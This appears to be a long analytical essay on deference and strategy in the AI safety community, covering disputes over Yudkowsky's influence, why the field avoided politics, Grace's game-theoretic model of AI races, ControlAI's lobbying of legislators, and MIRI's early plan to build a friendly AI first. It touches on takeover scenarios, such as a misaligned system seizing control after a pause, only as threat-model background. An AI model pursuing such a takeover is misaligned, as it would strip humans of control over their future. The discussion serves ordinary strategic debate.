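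A commenter who works on AI policy said that how well research trains strategic judgement depends on the kind of research. Interpretability has unusually quick feedback, so it trains this judgement poorly, while political science and the study of AI's effects on society may train it well. When Nanda asked how one could tell who was good at strategy, the commenter pointed mostly to people who had influenced government policy or had spotted an important idea years before others. The reply was that many highly influential politicians have been very incompetent in other ways. Spotting ideas early seems a better sign, but only if one also counts the early ideas that came to nothing.

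Another commenter doubted that audiences mistake research skill for strategic skill, since people ask film stars about geopolitics without thinking that acting teaches it. The commenter suggested that audiences ask Nanda about strategy because he is a prominent insider and they want to hear what insiders think. If so, explaining that research and strategy are different skills won't make much difference. Modesty from Nanda may not help either, since some listeners will take it as a sign of good judgement and trust him more.

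A LessWrong moderator raised the hardest problem, which is how to tell whose strategic opinions are good. Nanda admitted he had no great answer, but he looks for people who have made surprising predictions that came true, and for people whose positions he once thought ridiculous but later accepted. Readers with no background in the field can't easily do either, and one commenter argued that they have no realistic alternative to trusting researchers. Another suggested that if everyone's strategic judgement is worse than it looks, people may not need to change whom they listen to, but should be much less sure of what they hear.

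Nanda's advice to combine many people's views also has the problem that their errors can be correlated. He notes that people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most. Someone who carefully learns the views of ten strategists who have lunch together may have learned only two or three independent ones, so she also needs to know where each strategist's view came from.

### Benson-Tilsen's case against hidden deference

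Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk of human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Because so many people deferred to Yudkowsky, his early choices shaped the whole field. Benson-Tilsen thinks one result was that many people made the same mistake at once, putting too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means persuading everyone not to build AGI.

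Benson-Tilsen thinks people could have avoided concentrating strategic decisions in a few people by saying openly when they were deferring, without having to defer less. Nobody can become an expert on every important question, so everyone has to defer about most things. A newcomer who keeps hearing "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does" knows whose argument to examine, and can also check whether Yudkowsky actually believes it. Benson-Tilsen adds that people could have been more welcoming toward approaches they didn't want to work on themselves or didn't know how to evaluate.

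He sees the same pattern in the belief that AGI will arrive within ten years, which he thinks determined where most of the field's resources were going by late 2025. He thought this consensus was too confident and smaller than it looked. He would like people to name the one or two forecasters they rely on, so that he can argue with those forecasters instead of with a general mood. In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he adds that deference can cut people off from their own motivation to work on a problem.

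One reader objected that it is healthy to answer a challenge with the best argument available, even if one believes the conclusion for some other reason, because the group then learns how good its arguments are. Benson-Tilsen agreed and suggested giving both the best argument and the actual reason. In 2016, for example, he could have said that he was following Yudkowsky and then explained why decision theory might matter.

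### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai disputed the description of Yudkowsky as the best strategist. He listed five mistakes, said they had seemed obvious to him at the time, and said he had written posts and comments arguing against them. People could have caught some of these mistakes much more easily than others:

| Dai's criticism of Yudkowsky | How someone could have checked it then |
|---|---|
| He aimed to win by building safe AI first, and worried too little that this would inspire others to build AI | By predicting how other people would react |
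| He thought a small team could win that race while also taking the trouble to make its AI safe | By comparing the team with its likely rivals |
| He expected progress too soon on hard problems, including decision theory, which is still far from solved | By watching how quickly solutions came |
| He wrote very confidently and did not explicitly discourage people from deferring to him | By reading what he wrote |
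| He concentrates on the danger that misaligned AI will take over, and neglects other dangers | By listing other ways AI could go badly |

Benson-Tilsen replied that Dai was comparing Yudkowsky with an ideal strategist instead of asking what would have happened without him. He said Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than 20 years and had explained the danger so well in his writing that many people changed careers. Dai then proposed that someone can be good at explaining strategic background, such as why an AI might have goals that conflict with ours, without being good at choosing a direction or judging a whole approach. To choose well, a strategist has to think of all the most important considerations and weigh them sensibly, while a good explainer can leave some out. Dai thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining the background and that people wrongly trusted him on the choices too.

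Benson-Tilsen accepted that someone can be good at explaining the background without being good at strategy, but he considers the first strong evidence of the second. He also argued that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to make social victory possible, because Yudkowsky built the community that now argues for it. He thinks people can't blame Yudkowsky for neglecting persuasion without also giving him credit for this.

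That argument gives credit for influence, which is a poor guide to whose judgement to trust. Ben Garfinkel had made this point three years earlier in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He imagined that Yudkowsky had written the same essays but never published them, and that a magnetic storm had put the ideas into readers' heads instead. Yudkowsky would then have had no effect on anyone, but his opinions would be just as reliable as they are now.

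Garfinkel also thinks that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of it. Pioneers know their subject well, but they may be attached to it, and some arrived early only because they believed more than the evidence supported. He argued that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel warned readers in his post that he had cherry-picked the examples, and later admitted that he hadn't done enough to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long experience with the subject.

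An AI safety researcher replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have often never said anything bold. He thought deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is useful mainly for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky's exact probabilities matter much less. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually original but said this doesn't make his probabilities more reliable than other researchers'.

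Both have a point, and Dai's distinction helps show where each applies. Someone who had never heard that AI might be dangerous would have done well to read Yudkowsky before almost anyone else. But a funder deciding in 2016 how to divide money between research and persuasion needed someone who could compare the two, and having written good essays on why AI is dangerous was much weaker evidence of that ability.

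People in the thread also disagreed about what a good strategist does. One commenter proposed the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a better strategist than Yudkowsky. For pure strategic skill, the commenter named Amandeep Singh Gill, a United Nations envoy who had worked on international agreements about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Gill badly misunderstood how much AI would change the world. They disagreed because the commenter cared about getting governments to act, while Habryka cared about understanding the danger.

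### Whether anyone could have seen the mistakes

Another commenter thought that one of the main effects of Yudkowsky's work had been to draw talented young people into building AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010 and given good reasons. Someone replied that a LessWrong scandal from 2010 could have served as a warning. A member had posted a thought experiment, now known as Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that would punish people who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction helped to make it famous, which suggests that telling people an idea is dangerous can attract them to it. But the person who replied admitted that he hadn't predicted the effect of Yudkowsky's work on AI either.

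Dai's own objections are better evidence, because LessWrong posts and comments are dated and public. They can show that at least one person doubted Yudkowsky's strategy early on. To show that the mistakes were obvious, one would have to collect the strategic objections people made before about 2012 and check whether the critics' judgement was better than Yudkowsky's overall. The collection would have to include objections that turned out to be wrong, since a critic who objects to everything will sometimes be right.

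Some of the mistakes were easy to foresee. It didn't take a great strategist to doubt that a small team would beat every company and government in the world, or to notice that Yudkowsky sounded very sure. Predicting that warnings about AI would encourage people to build it was much harder. If ordinary readers could have seen the easier mistakes, it matters why so few of them objected. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky's other achievements or his confidence had dazzled people, or whether those who worked for MIRI had felt they should agree. Benson-Tilsen said that his own youth and wish to fit in had played a part, but that taking a salary had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

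### What Benson-Tilsen and Dai still dispute

The exchange ended badly, partly because each man misread the other. Dai took "best strategic thinker" as a justification for deferring to Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen meant that deference had done harm even though people had picked the best person to defer to. Dai admitted he had misunderstood but said the post had encouraged this by telling readers they could have avoided the failure without deferring any less. He then asked what had caused the deference. Benson-Tilsen saw the question as more of the same argument and banned him from commenting on his posts.

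About a day later Benson-Tilsen lifted the ban and published *The Charge of the Hobby Horse* (2025) under his username, TsviBT. In it he accused Dai of inventing a disagreement to talk about a favourite subject. Dai replied that this misrepresented him, and that his last comment had dropped the original point and asked a new question. The comment's text supports Dai on this, although his earlier comments kept arguing against a view that Benson-Tilsen had disowned. Benson-Tilsen later called the ban mildly bad but stood by the rest.

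Dai and Benson-Tilsen both think people deferred to Yudkowsky too much and that this did damage. They disagree about whether people could simply have not deferred, as Zack Davis, another LessWrong member, pointed out in a comment on Benson-Tilsen's post. Dai thinks anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen says each of those questions could take a whole career, and that he was in no position to answer them when he was starting out. Dai replied that Yudkowsky was also young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that Benson-Tilsen, unlike Yudkowsky, could build on Yudkowsky's essays. Benson-Tilsen did tell dozens of newcomers, roughly between 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer.

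In the example of the 50 forecasters, if the 40 copiers say whom they are copying, the group goes from about 1.5 usable opinions to ten, with almost no extra work. If they all think for themselves instead, as Dai wants, and become as good as the other ten, the group has 50 independent opinions. But if they are beginners whose errors are typically three times as large, each of their forecasts contains only a ninth as much information. Together the 40 would then add fewer than five opinions to the ten, after each had spent months or years on it.

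That favours Benson-Tilsen, but beginners have least to offer on tasks like estimating a date. Finding a neglected approach takes only one person to think of it, and a beginner might. In Ruth's case, if people were open about their deference, everybody would learn that the whole field depends on her essay but not what she missed, so somebody would still have to reopen the question. Openness about deference in 2016 would therefore have led to more work on persuasion only if it had also prompted someone to check Yudkowsky's reasoning, and people who thought him the best strategist alive might have seen no need.

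Being open about deference is also hard. A forecaster commenting on *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post, says he usually reports probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring, so that others don't defer to views he took from someone else. But he says he can't fully separate his own views from deferred ones, because he formed his views by talking to many people.

### Evidence of deference in AI safety

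Clarke ran the only survey that directly measures deference in AI safety. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most about AI timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

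This partly supports the complaint. A few people had a great deal of influence, and the survey's organisers thought that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions. Karnofsky also helped run Open Philanthropy, so at least one person whose forecasts others borrowed had a large say in what got funded. But Clarke had expected fewer respondents to name themselves and the rest to name a narrower range of people. By 2022 Yudkowsky was only one of several people whom respondents followed on timelines.

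Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, since people in the community admire those who form their own views. One later admitted to having been too eager to claim an independent view, when what they had was mostly confusion and beliefs picked up from friends. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey didn't ask how heavily they relied on each person. It also covered only timelines. Someone who takes a date from Cotra may still have thought hard about whether to do research or lobby governments, so the results provide little evidence for or against Benson-Tilsen's claim.

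Garfinkel offers a different kind of evidence, the response to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. According to Garfinkel, the essay provoked a big reaction despite containing no substantial new arguments, and it would have had far less effect if someone else had written it. He takes this as a sign that people respond to what Yudkowsky believes as well as to his reasons. That seems right, but people can react strongly to an essay without adopting its conclusion, and Garfinkel himself reacted by disagreeing.

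Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. A student might learn about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from people who read the same forum, and then publish research there. A few people's views could reach almost everyone through these channels, but the study doesn't measure how often members adopt a view without checking it.

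Money and friendship could make people agree even if nobody deferred. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the field, and that researchers often live with, work with and date one another in a few cities. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told the magazine that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A team chosen that way will tend to share its leader's assumptions.

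The article's best example is Nanda's own field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, many young researchers chose their subject because a few people liked it. But Transformer also quotes academics who give a more ordinary explanation, that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. Researchers can choose a subject because it is funded, without holding any view about strategy.

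People can also agree because they all reject the same outsiders. A commenter under Clarke's post called this anti-deference and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. If AI safety researchers dismiss Marcus's claims because they are his, they will all miss the same thing whenever he is right. Surveying people only about whom they trust will not reveal this.

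Another commenter proposed an experiment that could give clearer answers, in which people give a probability, see someone else's, and then give their own again. Researchers could tell some participants that the second estimate came from a celebrated AI researcher and others that it came from an unknown person with an excellent forecasting record. If participants moved further toward the celebrated researcher's estimate on questions about governments and companies, Nanda's complaint would have good support. To test Benson-Tilsen's complaint, researchers could ask people who joined the field around 2016 what first led them to choose technical research, and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time.

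Such interviews might well find that many people did follow Yudkowsky. That would help explain why so many made the same choice, but not why he and other early leaders preferred technical research to public persuasion. The leaders had reasons for staying out of politics, and some people who never deferred to anyone found those reasons convincing.

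## Why politics and public persuasion were avoided

In late 2022, people in AI safety still rarely proposed slowing AI down. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and had found it too hard, yet still thought that persuading others not to build a dangerous one was the unrealistic plan. She added that she saw only one corner of a large community. Benson-Tilsen's regret about "social victory" is much the same complaint.

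People usually attribute the avoidance of politics and public persuasion to a norm against discussing politics, scruples about persuasion, a belief that nobody could slow AI, or the kind of people the field recruited. The main cause affects how quickly the field could change, since a forum can drop a norm in a week but recruiting different people takes years.

### A rule about examples

The norm comes from Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). He argues that humans evolved in groups where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed. People therefore treat arguments as soldiers, defending every argument for their own side and attacking every argument for the other. His example is a stock puzzle from AI textbooks, which asks whether Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican.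 The puzzle is meant to teach reasoning from rules that have exceptions, and any two groups would do, but a Republican student may spend the lesson feeling insulted.

Yudkowsky's advice is narrow. He says that people making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, and should use Louis XVI if the point has to be political. He calls politics an important domain for individuals to apply their rationality to, but a terrible one to learn it in. He explicitly says he isn't asking people to be apolitical, and his advice gives no reason to avoid meeting with a senator. If someone's topic is an attempt to ban evolution from schools, he says they should write about it without blaming the whole Republican Party.

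The slogan spread further than the advice. LessWrong's 2017 front-page guidelines link to the essay, and one comment on the site is titled *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that courts also look for the truth by having two sides argue, so to be consistent, LessWrong members would have to stop debating murder trials, which they enjoyed. Another member found it odd that people could discuss ethics and taking over the world and expect never to reach a political controversy. Others always took "politics" to mean party loyalty, and thought the site discussed political principles all the time.

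There is little evidence that this norm kept AI safety out of politics. Grace lists well over a dozen reasons and motives for not trying to slow AI, and Yudkowsky's essay isn't among them. The norm also applied only to conversation, and many companies that discourage political arguments in the office still employ lobbyists. But a norm like this could do harm without forbidding anything. A student who reads LessWrong for five years and never sees anyone explain how a bill becomes law may conclude that clever people don't need to know.

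### Honesty and persuasion

Rationalists try to state their beliefs with as much confidence as they have, but campaigns tend to reward people who sound certain. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone and that a pause would probably help. She would get more signatures by saying "AI will kill us all" than by saying what she believes. Her likeliest allies might be illustrators who are angry about AI art and don't care about extinction. One reader, who considered Grace's essay among the most important posts of 2022, thought such alliances were probably a good idea but found it hard to join one without mixing the allies' beliefs into one's own. The reader also feared that the community would lose some of its ability to think clearly if it tried to slow AI.

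Fairness norms also make it harder to attack opponents. In a LessWrong argument over whether to treat AI companies as enemies, one member thought that anyone whose writing was likely to make readers think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. The other called this a selective demand for rigour, because praise doesn't have to meet the same standard, and argued that readers would end up with too kind a view of the companies. The first replied that strict standards make criticism more effective. Both effects are plausible, since a strict standard should lead to better but fewer criticisms. Having fewer criticisms would probably harm a research forum less than a campaign.

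Honesty can also be a reason to speak out. Soares's popular 2025 post asked people who fear AI to stop softening their warnings. ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, says it tells lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words". Honesty norms rule out spin, so they would keep people out of politics only if those people also believed that persuasion requires spin.

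### The belief that nobody could slow AI

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought pushing for it would also make AI researchers see safety people as enemies and Luddites. She also quotes Yudkowsky, who believed that if the leading companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Anyone who accepted this, whether independently or by deferring to Yudkowsky, had good reason to think public persuasion was a waste of time.

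She collected the objections she had heard and answered most of them:

| Objection | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| People will build any technology that is possible and valuable | Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed many, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering |
| It would take a miraculous global agreement | People can make the same choice separately, as when nearly everyone avoids eating sand |
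| It betrays friends who work at AI companies | Many of those friends are afraid of AI too, and nobody has a right to endanger the world |
| Ordinary people won't understand the danger | She has explained it to many strangers, including Uber drivers, without trouble |
| It would gain only a few years | Eight billion people would each have another year in which to help, and public opinion can change quickly |
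| Regulators don't understand AI | Ignorant regulation slows things down every day |
| Safety research is more useful once dangerous AI is close, so delay should come later | This could go either way |

Her answers vary in strength. A driver who agrees that robots sound dangerous may never vote on the issue. Ignorant regulation is good enough only if any kind of slowing helps, because a clumsy rule could also hold up safety research. In one of her own examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. The example shows that caution can hold back something valuable for decades, and that this can be a dreadful mistake.

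Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that no ban on anything as valuable and as far along as AI has ever been carried out competently enough for the same method to work on AI. Most of Grace's examples don't contradict him, since human cloning, for instance, never had a large industry behind it. If a technology is easiest to restrain before there is much money in it, then the best time to act was during the years when rationalists stayed out of politics, although very few voters or officials were worried about AI then.

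Alexander also doubted that the extra years would help much. He said what matters is how alarmed people are by the time AI becomes dangerous. If AI progress causes that alarm, slowing progress delays the alarm by just as long. This is a good objection to the hope that public opinion will change during a delay, but a weaker one to the hope that researchers will use the time, because some of their work doesn't depend on studying newer AI systems.

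Another critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, worried about what the field calls overhang. Computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, making it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

### When an arms race isn't one

The most common objection was that if careful people slow down, careless ones will win. Grace answers it with a small game. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds, that player takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that the AI destroys everything both players own. One player's average result is then:

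| | The other doesn't build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

When *p* is zero, this is an ordinary arms race. Each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, and this remains true until *p* reaches 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do what the other does. Above 90%, neither should build, even if the other does. In Grace's example, *p* is 50%, and both players lose six units if both build and nothing if neither does.

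She stresses that the numbers are made up. The least realistic assumption is that losing everything to a disaster is no worse than losing everything to a rival. Suppose instead that extinction is 100 times as bad, a loss of 1,000 units. The expected payoff of building alone becomes 9 − 1,010*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds about 0.9%. The 90% threshold doesn't change, because if the other player builds, the danger exists anyway. The median AI researcher in a survey Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. With these payoffs, a researcher who believes that should strongly want both sides to stop, but should keep building if he is sure the other side won't.

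People who agreed completely about the danger could therefore still disagree about slowing down because they expected different things from China or Facebook. The game assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If a race makes both of them careless, the case for joining it is weaker. Either way, the choice depends mainly on what the other side will do, and negotiation might change that. Someone who expects a race and therefore never tries to negotiate makes the race more likely.

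Grace also built a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, her opponent puts no effort into safety, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of her own safety work also benefits the opponent. Her best choice is still to put all her effort into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because making the likely winner's AI half as safe as it could be is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. She doesn't think these models are very good, but they make it hard to claim that racing is obviously right.

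She thought some attempt to slow AI was probably a good idea, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing it without thinking. According to *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the EA Forum, the idea has since become far more popular in the community. Her essay may have helped, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before she published it, which changed many people's minds about what the public would listen to.

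### People chosen for abstract problems

Yudkowsky started LessWrong partly to find and train safety researchers, which helps explain why it attracted people who like hard theoretical problems. Several of the motives Grace noticed would be common in such a group. Working out how to build a mind is a deep and absorbing project. Campaigning against someone else's work feels hostile, and people who love technology hate being on the same side as Luddites. Some also hope that advanced AI will let them live very long lives, and if it is delayed, they could die before it arrives.

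When MIRI (2024) announced that it was turning to policy and outreach, a commenter asked whether its staff were suited to this, since it had probably hired them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment. By the end of that year, MIRI was setting up several new teams for the work. It could presumably have hired such people ten years earlier if its leaders had believed that persuasion would succeed. Its earlier hiring therefore looks more like a result of their doubts about persuasion than a separate reason for avoiding politics. It would still have reinforced those doubts, because a staff of mathematicians seldom hears from anyone who has persuaded a government to change its policy.

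### Ngo's warning about success

Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, thinks the early recruits suited the early work. In a talk whose transcript he published in 2025, he divided the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three "waves", with admittedly rough dates:

| Period | What happened | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, about 2005–2013 | Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute set out the main ideas | Questioning what others take for granted and asking what would have the biggest effect |
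| Mobilisation | Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team started work | Carrying out projects, betting on a few huge successes, and firm rules against deceit |
| The third wave | ChatGPT, safety summits, government AI safety institutes and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Adapting quickly, good character, and making sure that a big effect is a good one |

The last change matters most for politics. Backing many long shots makes sense with start-ups, where investors lose some money if one fails, but a bad law may harm a whole country for decades. Ngo also thinks firm rules aren't enough in politics, where few lines are clear, so people have to be able to trust a campaigner's motives.

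Ngo would like the field to do more "sociopolitical thinking", which means looking for the large forces that will change societies over the coming decades. He starts with two: technology keeps increasing what a talented person can achieve, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who worry about powerful individuals tend to fear that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, so they want central control. Those who worry about bureaucracy fear that AI will let a few officials or companies control everyone else, so they want power spread out. Ngo thinks this disagreement could split AI safety along party lines. One commenter replied that the American left also fears concentrated power, citing its campaigns to break up technology companies.

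Ngo warned that a movement can harm its own cause, using environmentalism as his example. He claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that the environmental reviews they fought for now obstruct clean energy. He also blamed them for opposing geoengineering and golden rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He told the audience to take all this about 80% as strongly as he said it. He thought the AI safety movement could do similar damage by speeding AI up, putting control of it in too few hands, or supporting rules that stop companies from using safety techniques.

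Several readers objected to the example. One, a public critic of environmentalism, found the description too extreme to take seriously and pointed to the cleaner air and water that environmentalists had won. Another said that nuclear power also suffered from high construction costs, unsolved problems with waste, and disinformation from fossil fuel companies, and that geoengineering could be catastrophic if it went wrong. Ngo admitted that "caused" was sloppy without a qualifier, and that using the example so forcefully had probably hurt his own argument somewhat.

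Ngo's argument survives these corrections, because it doesn't require environmentalism to have been bad overall. If a movement can clean up rivers and still hold back nuclear power, AI safety could also achieve most of its goals and do serious harm in pursuing one of them. But the example isn't an argument for staying out of politics, because environmentalists also directed a great deal of money into solar power, as Ngo himself said. Grace also lists nuclear power, as evidence that public concern can slow a valuable technology. Both are right about it, so a campaign against AI could work and still be a mistake.

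### The turn to politics

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for making public communication and policy change its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote that the new objective was to convince major powers to shut down that development worldwide.

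Both reasons are beliefs about what would work. When MIRI made the decision, Yudkowsky's essay on politics was still on LessWrong, MIRI's standards of honesty hadn't obviously changed, and it hadn't yet hired the new teams. This is fairly good evidence that the belief about slowing AI had been the main obstacle, at least at MIRI. It isn't conclusive, because organisations don't always know or report their real reasons.

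In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026.

ControlAI has worked directly on legislators. It began sending unsolicited requests for meetings to British parliamentarians in late 2024 and has published its results:

| Date | Result reported |
|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians briefed, two debates in the House of Lords, and hearings in the Canadian Parliament |
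| February 2026 | Over 100 British parliamentarians supporting its campaign |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 British signatories |

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that the signatories call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and accept that superintelligence threatens national and global security and could cause human extinction. There has also been a cross-party amendment to a government bill. ControlAI explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that it first made lawmakers aware of the danger and later argued for prohibiting superintelligence.

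It also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. But Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

These figures are ControlAI's own, signing a statement is easy for a politician, and fewer than one in ten members of the two houses signed. Even so, the campaign is a reasonable test of the view that politicians won't listen to warnings of extinction. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 British parliamentarians, so if most of the signatories came from those meetings, more than half of the people it met agreed to sign. Byrnes's prediction that everyone would side with technology looks too pessimistic for Britain in 2025. It might still have been right in 2015, when campaigners had no chatbot that wrote fluent English to show sceptical politicians.

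### Whether members undermined one another's advocacy

Once both camps were talking to the public, each accused the other of hindering its work. In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on X that effective altruists had brought bad habits into AI safety. He thought they spun what they said and played down their fears to look respectable and gain influence. He also said they demanded proof that governments could cooperate, but didn't demand proof that alignment would succeed. He named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example, along with "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". If he is right, the public has been slow to understand the danger partly because many of the experts were hiding what they believed.

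Scott Alexander replied that they had hidden very little. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development. Alexander thought that AI safety should try many desperate strategies at once, and he in turn accused MIRI and some people in PauseAI, a campaign group, of sabotaging all the others to force people into theirs. He often met people who said that MIRI had put them off the subject until they read his writing.

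Buck Shlegeris thought Bensinger and Alexander were both badly wrong. He said Bensinger had misdescribed the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and that MIRI spends very little of its effort attacking allies. He also doubted that MIRI was to blame for Amodei's difficulty in persuading people, most of whom have never heard of MIRI. Bensinger apologised for lumping different groups together. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, but continued to object to Bensinger and some of PauseAI.

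Another commenter still thought Bensinger was roughly right about Anthropic's leaders, and remembered Ajeya Cotra saying similar things. Shlegeris asked ChatGPT to search her writing for examples. It found caveats and a request not to share a draft report widely, but he saw nothing that resembled telling people to play down their fears. The commenter answered that the remarks might have been in conversations or private documents, which ChatGPT's search can't rule out.

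Neither side identified a campaign that had lost support because of what the other said. A convincing case would be a legislator who refused to sign ControlAI's statement after an adviser from another AI safety group called it extreme, or an official who stopped listening to moderate advisers because he associated them with PauseAI. Either could happen without sabotage. A minister could hear from one visitor that careful rules will let companies build superintelligence safely, and from another that nobody can build it safely. Both visitors would be honest, but each would make the other less convincing. Alexander's plan of trying everything at once works best when the strategies have different audiences, but these two strategies share an audience.

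### Advocacy or incidents

Widely reported AI incidents in 2026 make it hard to tell how much of that year's political interest in AI risk came from campaigning. Later incidents can't have caused the two House of Lords debates, which had both taken place by January. For other cases, ControlAI's British signatures provide a baseline of about seven a month, or 125 in about 17 months. If that rate rose sharply in the weeks after an incident and then fell back, the incident probably mattered, but if it rose only when ControlAI hired more staff, the campaigning probably did.

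Comparing countries would help more, because news of an incident reaches them all at once and ControlAI doesn't. By March 2026 it was working in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* includes a plan to establish itself in the rest of the G7, which leaves France, Italy and Japan for comparison. Suppose a researcher counted the legislators who had warned of AI risk in a speech during the year before an incident and the year after it, and found this:

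| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Country without briefings | 4% | 12% |
| Country with briefings | 10% | 24% |

The incident alone would account for a rise of eight percentage points and the briefings alone for six. Added to the starting 4%, that makes 18%, so the remaining six points would come from the combination. This is plausible because a legislator who has heard the argument for AI risk may see an incident as a warning, while one who hasn't may see a software fault. In that case, it would be a mistake to ask which of the two caused the change. The comparison could also mislead because ControlAI may start in countries where it expects a good reception.

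Asking politicians what changed their minds would be less reliable. They would probably give the incidents too much credit, because it sounds better to have responded to events than to have been persuaded by a lobbyist. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" might do the same, though anything they wrote about AI before 2026 would help to check their answers.

ControlAI could produce better evidence itself at almost no cost, because it still has hundreds of British parliamentarians to approach. If it contacted them in random order, anyone could compare those it had briefed with those it had not yet contacted, and both groups would have read the same news.

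## The charge that the community's strategies made AI risk worse

ControlAI can count the politicians who sign its statement. It is much harder to judge the AI safety community's older and larger plans, such as building safe AI before anyone else or joining the companies that build AI. Some critics think the community had plenty of strategy but that these plans brought the danger closer.

### MIRI's plan to build safe AI first

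MIRI had the earliest plan, which was to build a friendly AI itself. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky argued that the future might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to reach some key threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. An unfriendly AI that got there first could wipe out humanity, while a friendly one could protect people and stop anyone from building an unfriendly one.

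Wei Dai's 2025 essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* reopened the argument over this plan. By his account, around 2013 MIRI meant to have a small team, with perhaps one philosopher in it, build an AI that would repeatedly improve its own design. That is little philosophical expertise for deciding what an immensely powerful machine should value, a question philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years. A team that thinks it is in a race also has a strong incentive to decide that its answer is good enough.

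A small chance of success can justify such a plan only if trying does little harm. Suppose the risk of human extinction from AI is 20% if MIRI never tries to build a friendly AI, and that MIRI has a 2.5% chance of building one first if it tries. If the attempt has no side effects, it lowers the risk to 19.5%. But if it also draws other people into building AI, so that the risk is 25% whenever MIRI fails, the overall risk rises to about 24.4%.

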